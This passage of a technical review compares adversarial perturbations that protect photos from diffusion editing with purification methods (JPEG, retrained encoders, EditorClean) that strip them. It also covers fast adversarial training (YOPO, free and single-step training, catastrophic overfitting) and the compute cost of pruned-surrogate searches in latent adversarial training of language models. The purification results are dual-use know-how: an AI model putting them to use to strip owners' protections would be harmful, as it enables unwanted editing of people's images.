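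The models differ in more than the encoder, but DiT and Guided Diffusion are a fairly close pair because both were trained on ImageNet. The result for DeepFloyd's second stage is weaker evidence because that stage also receives a small copy of the image as a guide. Xue and Chen left this copy unchanged during the attack, so it may have helped the model recover the original.

The contrast suggests that an upstream component works well as a surrogate when the full model's weakness lies in that component. In a latent model, the encoder turns a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the latent, and the denoiser preserves it. A search on the encoder therefore covers the step where most of the damage happens. A pixel model has no encoder, so leaving out its denoiser would leave nothing to search.

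In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) dispute that pixel models are robust. Their attack disturbs the features inside the denoiser instead of raising its error, and they report that it is effective against the main editing methods based on pixel models. They build the perturbation with an encoder and decoder that don't belong to the model under attack. They agree that pixel models can resist pixel-level attacks, but say these models remain vulnerable to changes at what they call the perceptual level. This is compatible with Xue and Chen's result, because the denoiser has weaknesses of its own that their searches didn't reach.

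### Purification and changed encoders

A protective perturbation has to keep working after the photograph's owner has lost control of the image. Anyone who downloads it can compress it, resize it or pass it through another model before editing. Researchers call this purification. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that ordinary JPEG compression let people edit images protected by PhotoGuard's encoder attack.

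Xue and Chen found JPEG much less effective. In their test, edits of unprotected images had an FID of 166, and the encoder attack raised this to 375. JPEG lowered it only to 359, and cropping and resizing lowered it to 295. Purifying with a latent diffusion model didn't help (385), while an earlier method that uses a pixel model lowered it to 220. This difference between the purifiers fits their account of the weakness, because a latent purifier has to pass the image through an encoder that is vulnerable to the same perturbation.

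*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test. They computed six kinds of protection on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and tested them on 2,100 editing tasks. One of their purifiers rebuilds the image using a retrained encoder and the original decoder. They trained this encoder for about an hour on some 2,000 public images with added noise, to map each noisy image to the latent of its clean version. Another purifier, EditorClean, adds noise to the image and uses a 12-billion-parameter transformer to reconstruct it.

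The table gives the FID between edits of protected and clean photographs on v1.5. The bottom row is a control in which unprotected photographs were purified.

| Protection | No purification | JPEG | Retrained encoder | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 69.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 33.6 | 29.9 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 21.1 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
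| None | – | 14.4 | 26.7 | 19.3 |

The control matters because purification also changes the photograph. With the retrained encoder, edits of photographs protected by DiffusionGuard were no further from the clean edits than edits of unprotected photographs, so the protection had no measurable effect left. PhotoGuard kept a little of its effect (33.7 against 26.7). A perturbation computed on one encoder therefore loses most of its effect when the image passes through a retrained version of that encoder.

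PhotoGuard and Mist, which both target the encoder's latent, resisted EditorClean best of the six, but adding more noise before the reconstruction lowered both to about 26. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues attribute EditorClean's success partly to its different architecture, but they also trained it specifically to remove noise. A purifier trained the same way on Stable Diffusion would show how much the architecture contributes.

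### Newer editors

PhotoGuard's perturbations made on Stable Diffusion v1.5 worked about as well on v2.0, where they gave an FID of 67.5. This is presumably because the two versions have similar encoders.

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues gave photographs protected on v1.5 to five other editors with a different architecture, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report edits about as good as those of clean photographs. They show only a few examples and no measurements. When they recomputed three of the protections on one of the five, Step1X-Edit, the perturbations severely distorted its edits. So the newer architecture is also vulnerable, but the search has to run on the right model. EditorClean then reduced the FID of these edits from 118–126 to 52–57.

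### Replies from those who defend protection

Salman and colleagues expected cropping, filters and rotation to weaken their perturbations, and suggested making the search account for such changes. *VETO* (2026) does this for the recent editor FLUX.2. Each update uses the photograph and four altered versions of it (cropped, resized, rotated and JPEG-compressed). On 300 test cases, this improved protection after each of these changes, and after JPEG compression followed by resizing, a combination the search had not included. Using five versions per update also requires more computation, which offsets some of the savings from using a surrogate.

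Other defenders design perturbations to survive purification by diffusion models. *AntiPure*, from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), reached an FID of 90.8 on a set of face images, compared with 72.3 for PhotoGuard. The earlier method CAAT reached 89.1, so most of AntiPure's advantage over PhotoGuard isn't unique to its design. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) claims robustness to noise, blur, JPEG compression and resizing. A larger perturbation also survives JPEG compression better, but *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that it leaves visible noise in the photograph.

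Protection that survives one purifier may not survive another, and the person editing the photograph can try several and keep the best result. Scoring each protected image by its worst result is therefore a fairer test than taking an average, and *BlurGuard* (2025) does this over seven purification methods, including one based on a pixel model.

None of these methods gives the owner access to a commercial editor's encoder. *MIRAGE* notes that most of the strongest editors are available only through an interface that hides the model's internals, so the owner cannot run the encoder search, which takes less compute, on them. Salman and colleagues proposed that developers offer protection for their own models and train later models to respond to the old perturbations.

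## Adversarial training that searches through only some layers

If a search uses only a fixed surrogate, an error in the surrogate's gradient can send every step in the wrong direction. The search can instead run the full model at intervals and only a small part of it in between. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) did this for adversarial training of image classifiers. Its method, YOPO, uses the whole network to find which changes in the first layer's output would raise the loss, then updates the image several times using the first layer alone.

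### The update and its two loops

Write the network as later(first(x + δ)), where "first" is the first layer and "later" is everything after it. As with an image encoder, the gradient has the form Jᵀp, where J now holds the derivatives of the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing p takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, but once p is known, the rest involves only one layer. YOPO therefore computes p, holds it constant, and repeats

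δ ← Π(δ + α · Jᵀp)

with J recalculated at each new δ.

In YOPO-m-n, the outer loop makes m full passes, each of which refreshes p, and the inner loop makes n first-layer updates after each refresh. YOPO-5-3 updates the perturbation 15 times with five full passes, while PGD would need 15 full passes. YOPO also sums the weight gradients from all m perturbations before changing the weights, whereas ordinary PGD training uses only the final perturbation.

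Zhang and colleagues justify freezing p with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from optimal control. They infer from it that the perturbation is coupled only to the weights of the first layer. But the theorem describes an optimum, where p has its optimal value. Until the search reaches that optimum, p changes whenever δ does, in a way that depends on the later layers.

### A frozen gradient going stale

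Suppose the input is a single number u, the first layer doubles it to give z = 2u, and the later layers turn z into a loss of 6z − z². Then p = 6 − 2z. The search starts at u = 0.5, where z = 1 and p = 4. With a step size of 0.05, every update made with this p adds 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.4 to u and therefore 0.8 to z.

| Updates since p was computed | z | Frozen p | True p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
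| 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 7.56 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 8.84 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4 | −0.8 | 8.84 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4 | −2.4 | 7.56 |

The loss peaks at z = 3, but updates with the frozen gradient keep increasing z past that point. The third update does not raise the loss, and the fourth lowers it. If the search recomputes p after the second update, p is 0.8 and the next two updates are much smaller. They bring z to 2.92 and the loss to 8.99, close to the maximum of 9. This search also makes four updates, but it uses two full passes instead of one.

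In general, the error in p is zero at each refresh and at most β‖Δz‖ afterwards. Here Δz is the change in the first layer's output since the refresh, and β is the fastest rate at which the later layers' gradient can change (2 in the example). Longer steps or more updates between refreshes allow a larger error.

Unlike YOPO, the pruned model of He and colleagues can give a wrong gradient even at the first step, and the search cannot correct it. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, similarly found that approximate gradients gave faster but weaker attacks, and that extra steps did not help. YOPO also always uses the current weights, so it has no separate copy that goes out of date during training.

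One could periodically correct the gradient of a pruned surrogate. A single pass through the full model would give the difference between the full model's gradient and the surrogate's at the starting point, and the search could add this difference to the surrogate's gradient at every later step. He et al. did not try this.

### Accuracy and training time

Zhang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm limit of 8/255, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD.

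| Training method | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 90.1 | 39.2 | 1,134 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.7 | 43.9 | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.3 | 47.0 | 2,713 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 did slightly better under attack than ten-step PGD and trained in less than a fifth of the time. But much of the saving comes from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. Each epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and about 26 with ten-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it learns from every intermediate perturbation, but they don't report a PGD run of 40 epochs.

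A second experiment removed this difference. It used TRADES, a training objective that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. All runs lasted 105 epochs and updated the weights using only the final perturbation. On a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18, YOPO-3-4 reduced training time from 633 to 259 minutes, and accuracy under attack rose from 44.5% to 46.1%.

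Even here, the first-layer updates may add little to the search. If the first layer is a plain convolution, J is the same everywhere. With p frozen, all n updates then point in the same direction, and under a max-norm limit they have the same effect as one update n times as long. The kind of network Zhang and colleagues used normally begins with such a convolution. With their step size of 2/255, YOPO-5-3 would then amount to five PGD steps of 6/255, and YOPO-3-5 to three steps of 10/255. The right comparison would be PGD with these longer steps, since a search on the full model could take them with no extra computation.

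### Fewer steps on the full model

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use the full network and compute the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass, so they update both at once. To give each image several updates, they train on the same batch m times in a row, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. The perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next.

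With eight repeats, the free method trained a Wide ResNet in 785 minutes, and the network kept 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%, while training without an attack took 780 minutes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) later reported a similar 46.1% for the free method on a slightly deeper network.

Free training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1, except that it changes the weights after every pass. Comparing free training with YOPO therefore helps show what additional first-layer updates achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' test, free training with eight repeats reached 47.0% accuracy in 667 minutes, while YOPO-5-3 reached 48.0% in 476 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues matched YOPO's 47.98% on the same architecture by using ten repeats, which gave 48.03%. The additional updates seem to replace some full passes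 without making the final network more robust.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reduced the search to a single step. They start from a random perturbation within the limit of 8/255, take one step of 10/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result back to the limit. Each batch needs two backward passes, one to perturb the images and one to update the weights. They also sped up all the methods with lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table shows how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

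| Training method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step | 15 | 6.3 |

The original code for seven-step PGD training took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, with a different network and 205 epochs. The training schedule and the choice of network can evidently affect training time far more than the search does, which is another reason to be careful with YOPO's fivefold saving. In longer runs, single-step training reached only 46.1% in 12 minutes, while PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes.

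YOPO's advantage over five-step PGD training is much larger on handwritten digits, but this may be because the PGD steps were too short to reach the perturbation limit. With a limit of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues found that five-step PGD training gave 42.4% accuracy under attack, while YOPO-5-10 gave 96.3% with the same number of full passes. Forty-step PGD training gave 96.6%. Wong and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with the same limit and got 88.8% with a single step and 89.9% with 40, so a few steps can be enough on this task if they are long enough.

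### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, the network's accuracy under multi-step attack can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training images, while the network still resists the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 it occurred when the search started from the unperturbed image, and when it took a step of 16/255 from a random start. Both runs ended with 0% accuracy under PGD and more than 85% on clean images.

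They suggest that the perturbations in these runs were too uniform. A step of 8/255 from the clean image changes almost every pixel by exactly the limit, and so does a step of 16/255 from any starting point in the permitted range. The network can learn to resist these extreme changes while remaining vulnerable to smaller ones.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 thesis, reports an early warning sign: shortly before the collapse, the attack step begins to lower the loss on a few training images. This is the same problem as with the stale gradient. In the numerical example, six updates with the frozen p would lower the loss from 5 to 1.16. YOPO with m = 1 and a plain convolution as its first layer is a single-step method, so it would presumably face the same risk of collapse.

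Several remedies add little computation. Wong and colleagues run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy collapses, which rescued their two failed runs at 39% and 40% accuracy. The thesis penalises the abnormal examples and reports that this eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that shapes the step, which takes about 2% more training time than the plain single-step method. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, its classifier kept 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, within half a percentage point of the best single-step methods.

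Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drifting weights. Whatever the cause, an occasional PGD attack on the full model detects the collapse. The same check would show whether a pruned surrogate had stopped producing useful perturbations.

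*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains with one set of adversarial variables that it keeps from batch to batch and updates three times per batch. These variables could get stuck at a local extremum during training, which would make the adversarial loss useless, so the evaluation starts with new variables and takes more steps.

### Recomputing only the layers that change

YOPO refreshes the later layers on a fixed schedule. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) instead recomputes a layer's output at each PGD step only if the layer's input has changed by more than a threshold since the previous step. Otherwise the layer reuses its old output, and an approximate gradient replaces the one that the reuse would have set to zero.

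In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the threshold began at 10% and fell to zero over 200 epochs. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, then recovered as the threshold fell. The best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of ordinary PGD training, with under 30% of the computation. The saving in running time may be smaller, because the 30% is a count of operations and a layer that reuses its output still needs a multiplication in the backward pass.

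The published rule can also leave the search using only the gradient from its first step. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, that step changed the input to layer 17 by 47% but the input to layer 1 by only 1.2%. With a 10% threshold, layer 1 would never recompute, so its output and the output of every later layer would stay constant. If the implementation follows the rule exactly, early training resembles single-step training with a long step, which could explain the temporary drop in robustness. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop more generally to frequent reuse.

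### Selected layers of transformers

Hou and colleagues did not test transformers, and no one seems to have published a YOPO-style refresh for a language model. Recent work on transformers more often shortens the search by perturbing a hidden state, as in latent adversarial training (LAT). If the perturbation enters after layer 8 of a 32-layer model, each search step runs through only the remaining 24 layers, which cuts computation by about a quarter. The gradient for that hidden state is exact, so there is no transfer error.

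*Where to Defend?* (2026) uses this kind of search on a transformer for communication systems, with five steps, a limit of 0.3 and a step size of 1. Each step is long enough to push every entry to the limit, so the final perturbation depends directly only on the signs of the last gradient. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) perturbs language models to make their answers less sensitive to a prompt's wording. Average performance depended little on which layer was perturbed, so a later layer might give similar results with a shorter search. The 2025 method *TESSER* blocks gradients through the attention modules of a vision transformer's deeper layers, but it does so to improve transfer to other models, not to reduce computation.

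Adversarial training can also limit which weights it changes, separately from which layers it searches through. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the parameters in a vision transformer accounted for 67.7% of the gradient during adversarial training. Under four attacks, training only the highest-scoring weights, 3.6% of the model, gave better robustness than training all of them.

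This might suggest that a search could run on the same few weights. Setting the top 5% of weights to zero in a robust model reduced accuracy under attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while removing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.5%. But removing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so those weights matter to the classifier as a whole. The experiment also doesn't show that they would work without the other 95%. The method runs the attack and the backward pass through the full network, so it reduces memory use but not the number of operations.

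## What a surrogate search costs in total

A surrogate reduces the computation needed for each search step, but finding the sub-network, checking its perturbations on the full model, and searching again when they fail all add computation. Whether the total is lower depends on how many searches reuse the same sub-network.

### The break-even number of searches

Suppose a search takes k steps, and each step costs c on the full model and s on the surrogate. Let A be the one-off cost of localisation, v the cost of checking one perturbation on the full model, and q the share of searches that the researcher has to repeat on the full model. For n examples, the totals are

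full model: n · k · c

surrogate: A + n · (k · s + v + q · k · c)

The surrogate comes out ahead once

n > A / (k · (c − s) − v − q · k · c)

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of examples is enough.

Repeating failed searches on the full model adds the most compute when that model is robust. If half the examples resist every attack within the size limit, the surrogate's perturbations will fail on at least that half. A researcher can't tell from a failure whether the surrogate produced a poor perturbation or no perturbation within the limit would have worked, so she has to repeat at least half the searches. The surrogate then saves compute only if each of its steps takes less than half the compute of a step on the full model.

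Adversarial training largely avoids both extra terms. It already computes the full model's loss on each perturbation, so v is zero, and it trains on weak perturbations instead of repeating the search, so q is also zero. A poor surrogate therefore makes the trained model less robust rather than increasing the compute needed.

### Counting operations

He et al. estimate computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations, i.e. single additions or multiplications). In a forward pass, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2NT operations for T tokens. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the hidden states takes about another 2NT. Computing gradients for all the weights too adds about 2NT more.

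A backward pass can stop at the layer where the perturbation or the defence enters. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers. On IMDB, the attack was at layer 4, so its gradient crosses 19 layers, and the ReFT module was at layer 12, so its gradient crosses 11. One PGD step on the full model therefore takes (2 + 2 × 19/24)NT, or about 3.58NT. The table applies the published formulas to one training example, with eight PGD steps and two-thirds of the parameters in MLP blocks.

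| Part of the training step | LAT | ReFT, full-model search | ReFT, 25% of MLP neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, forward passes | 16.0 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Search, backward passes | 12.7 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Update, forward passes | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Update, backward passes | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 42.7 | 34.5 | 29.7 |

The complete method uses 30% less compute than LAT. About 19 of those percentage points come from the ReFT defence and about 11 from the surrogate. Two of LAT's units of compute come from an extra forward pass that only records the shape of the hidden states, so removing that pass from LAT would reduce the saving.

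With the defence held fixed, pruning reduces the total from 34.5 to 29.7, a ratio of 0.86 calculated from the formulas of He and colleagues. Their paper instead gives 0.804, the basis for their claim that pruning saves about 20%. For the formulas to give 0.804, the MLP blocks would have to hold about 94% of the parameters, so a saving of about 14% seems more likely.

The paper also gives two averages for the whole method across the three language models, 29.6% in the abstract and 48.1% in the results. The higher average uses a table that lists LAT at about 58 units per example, while the appendix formula gives between 42 and 43.5. Using the formula's LAT values instead reproduces the 29.6%, so the lower average is probably the corrected one. But it seems to include no saving from pruning on Llama. The 139.8 trillion operations listed for that model match the formula for an unpruned search,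 and pruning should have reduced them to about 121 trillion.

The training update takes 5.8 of the 34.5 units, or 17%, and would still be needed if the surrogate required no computation. A surrogate can therefore save at most 83% with this defence.

### The same budget on the full model

Pruning saves 4.8 units per example. One PGD step on the full model takes 3.58 units, so cutting the full-model search from eight steps to about 6.7 would save the same amount. Six steps on the full model would bring the total to 27.3 units, which is less than the total with eight steps on the surrogate, and every gradient would be exact.

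He and colleagues report no test with fewer steps on the full model, so nobody knows whether the surrogate does better than this simpler way to save computation. Two findings on images give reason to doubt that it does. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a few steps on small images, and image classifiers trained with a single step can come fairly close to those trained with many. Smaller surrogates compare no better. A search with half the MLP neurons pruned takes as much computation as 5.3 steps on the full model, and a search with three-quarters pruned takes as much as four. Those two surrogates gave almost no protection on IMDB, so a four-step search on the full model would need to give only a little protection to do better.

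The formulas also count a complete forward pass for every PGD step, although the search only has to run the layers after the one it perturbs. Skipping the earlier layers would save about 3.3 units on Pythia, more than two-thirds of what pruning saves. On Qwen, where the attack was at layer 18 of 36, it would save about 8.4 units, compared with less than 5 for pruning.

A larger saving in computation is possible because in Pythia, Llama and Qwen, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The search changes only the last 20 tokens, so in a 512-token input the hidden states of the first 492 never change. A program could compute those states once, store what the last 20 tokens need from them, and run each search step on 20 tokens instead of 512. By the same counting rule, this would reduce the search from 28.7 units to about 1.1, and the whole training step from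 34.5 to about 7.

The actual time saved would be smaller, because graphics cards run such short passes inefficiently and the counting rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens in attention. Even so, an exact search organised this way would probably need much less computation than the pruned search as the formulas describe it. A surrogate could reduce the computation further, but the possible saving would be far smaller.

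### Measured time and memory

He et al. also timed their code on an Nvidia H200 graphics card, with inputs of up to 512 tokens and eight search steps. Their comparison includes continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the token embeddings and trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

| Model | Method | Seconds per step | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 0.791 | 25.3 |
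| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 0.652 | 25.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT with ReFT | 0.444 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | CAT | 0.861 | 51.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT | 0.647 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT with ReFT | 0.565 | 14.8 |

The ReFT method took 31.8% less time than LAT on Pythia, close to the estimate. On Qwen it took only 12.7% less, although the estimated FLOP saving was about 41%, or 34% if both methods attack the same layer. He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to fixed overheads, such as starting each operation on the card and moving data in memory. These overheads don't shrink when a matrix gets narrower, so a pruned model can save much less time than its operation count suggests.

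Peak memory fell by 56.6% on Pythia and 73.8% on Qwen. Freezing weights explains some of the drop, because frozen weights need no stored gradients or optimiser values. It can't explain all of it, since CAT trains under 1% as many parameters as the model has and still used about as much memory as LAT. The ReFT update also has a shorter backward pass, so it keeps fewer intermediate values. Pruning is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because a separate pruned copy adds to the memory the full model uses.

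None of these measurements isolates the surrogate's effect. The timing table lists "LAT-ReFT" without a pruning ratio, and the paper sometimes uses that name for the defence with an unpruned search, so the timed search may not have used a surrogate. Timing the same defence with and without pruning would show how much time the surrogate saves in practice.

### Why zeros often save no time

A graphics card multiplies matrices in blocks, and a zero inside a block takes as long to process as any other number. Software can skip the zeros, but it then has to record where the nonzero weights are and fetch them from scattered places in memory. Unless the hardware supports the pattern of zeros, this extra work can take longer than the multiplications it avoids.

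Removing whole neurons works better than zeroing individual weights because it leaves smaller matrices without gaps. In Pythia-1.4B, hidden states have 2,048 entries and each MLP block has 8,192 neurons. Removing a quarter of the neurons shrinks both of the block's matrices from 2,048 × 8,192 to 2,048 × 6,144. Setting a random quarter of the weights to zero leaves both at their original size.

Setting even whole neurons to zero does not reduce computation until they are removed from the matrices. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for finding and using circuits. The library's pruning function sets unwanted attention heads and MLP components to zero, which leaves the number of operations unchanged. The number falls only when a separate export step deletes these components and writes a smaller model.

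Circuits made of connections are harder to turn into a faster network. In the full model, all the heads in a layer read the same hidden state. If a circuit removes different connections to different heads, each head needs its own version of that state, and building these versions adds work. A circuit that keeps only 1% of the connections, but at least one into every component, could take longer to run than the full model.

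### The cost of finding the sub-network

The score that He and colleagues use takes one forward and one backward pass per calibration example, or about 4 units. They don't count this in their estimates, and they describe the calibration set only as small. Each search saves 4.8 units, so it takes about one search per calibration example to offset the computation used for scoring.

Methods for finding circuits need very different amounts of compute. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the model's output changes little. This takes at least one forward pass per connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each connection, for all connections at once. It runs the model on a clean input and a contrasting one, then multiplies the difference in each activation by a gradient, which takes two forward passes and one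 backward pass. Learned masks need a forward and a backward pass for every training step.

The next table converts these counts into the units above. The last column shows how many searches it takes to save as many units as each localisation example requires, if every search saves 4.8 units, as on Pythia.

| Method | Units per localisation example | Searches to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 4 | 1 |
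| EAP | 6 | 1.3 |
| Learned mask, 1,000 rounds | 4,000 | 840 |
| ACDC, 32,000 connections | 64,000 | 13,400 |
| ACDC, 1.6 million connections | 3.2 million | 670,000 |

The default for one mask-learning method in Seth and colleagues' library is 1,000 rounds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, of which ACDC kept 68 for the greater-than task. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,592,881 connections in Llama-2-7B-chat and uses 100 examples to find its circuits. With that many examples, it would take about 67 million searches on the surrogate to save as much compute as ACDC would use to find it. A much smaller surrogate would save more per search, but even one that used no compute would reduce these break-even numbers only by a factor of six.

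Measured times show a similar gap between ACDC and the rest. Seth and colleagues ran several methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using 256 examples to find each circuit and 256 to evaluate it. For the score in the table, they set everything outside the circuit to zero and compared the circuit's performance with the full model's. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the contrasting inputs.

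| Method | Seconds, including evaluation | Score of the isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 63 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 66 | 0.88 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 87 | 0.70 |
| ACDC | 3,322 | 0.04 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the contrasting input and the clean input. ACDC scored low partly because the test forced its set of connections into a fixed number of components. The learned mask was as fast as EAP here, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to running time on a small model.

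The gap widens as models grow. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an Nvidia A100 to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while both versions of EAP took under ten seconds. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) drops the backward pass. It records activations in one forward pass and uses sparse regression to work out which components depend on which. It reports accuracy comparable to EAP's in less time, but its method looks for dependencies between components and doesn't directly test whether the resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour.

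The faster methods can choose worse sub-networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that on the docstring task, EAP's scores account for only about 27% of the variance in the effects measured by replacing activations. EAP still recovers known circuits better than ACDC, because only the ranking of the connections matters. But in Llama-2-7B-chat, Mehrbod and colleagues found that EAP circuits with less than 10% of the connections reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, while learned masks of similar size did well. A learned mask may therefore be worth the extra computation for a small surrogate.

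*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) suggests running EAP first and then ACDC on the connections that remain. If EAP left 1% of Llama-2-7B-chat's connections, ACDC would have about 16,000 to test instead of 1.6 million. That is still a lot of computation for a surrogate, though it may be reasonable for someone who wants to understand the circuit.

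### When training changes the model

Localisation on an unchanged model doesn't need repeating for every new batch. Seth and colleagues found circuits from three different samples of the same task in each of six language models. On average, two such circuits shared 80% to 92% of their combined components. Checking this stability can be quick. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), finding a circuit for one image class in ResNet-101 took about one second, and repeating the procedure on 1,000 subsets of the images took 2.4 seconds in total, because the program stored each image's scores and reused them.

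If training updates all the weights, copying the new weights into the surrogate is easy, but the neurons may also need new scores. No one seems to have measured how quickly the scores change during full adversarial training.

The break-even formula limits how often rescoring is worthwhile. With 256 calibration examples, one round of activation-times-gradient scoring takes about 1,024 units, as much as the surrogate saves over 214 searches, or 27 updates in batches of eight. Rescoring every 27 updates would therefore use up the whole saving, while rescoring every 270 would use a tenth of it. With ACDC on a network of 32,000 connections, it would take over three million searches to recover the compute used for scoring on the same 256 examples. Each of He and colleagues' training sets has 20,000 examples, so one pass through the data would provide far too few searches.

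Rescoring the neurons on a fixed schedule is probably wasteful, since the weights change faster at some stages of training than at others. Occasional searches on the full model could show when rescoring is needed, and running them on one batch in every hundred would use about 6% of the compute that the surrogate saves. If the surrogate's perturbations achieve a smaller share of the possible loss increase than before, the neurons need new scores. If rescoring doesn't restore that share, the surrogate has become too small to stand in for the full model.
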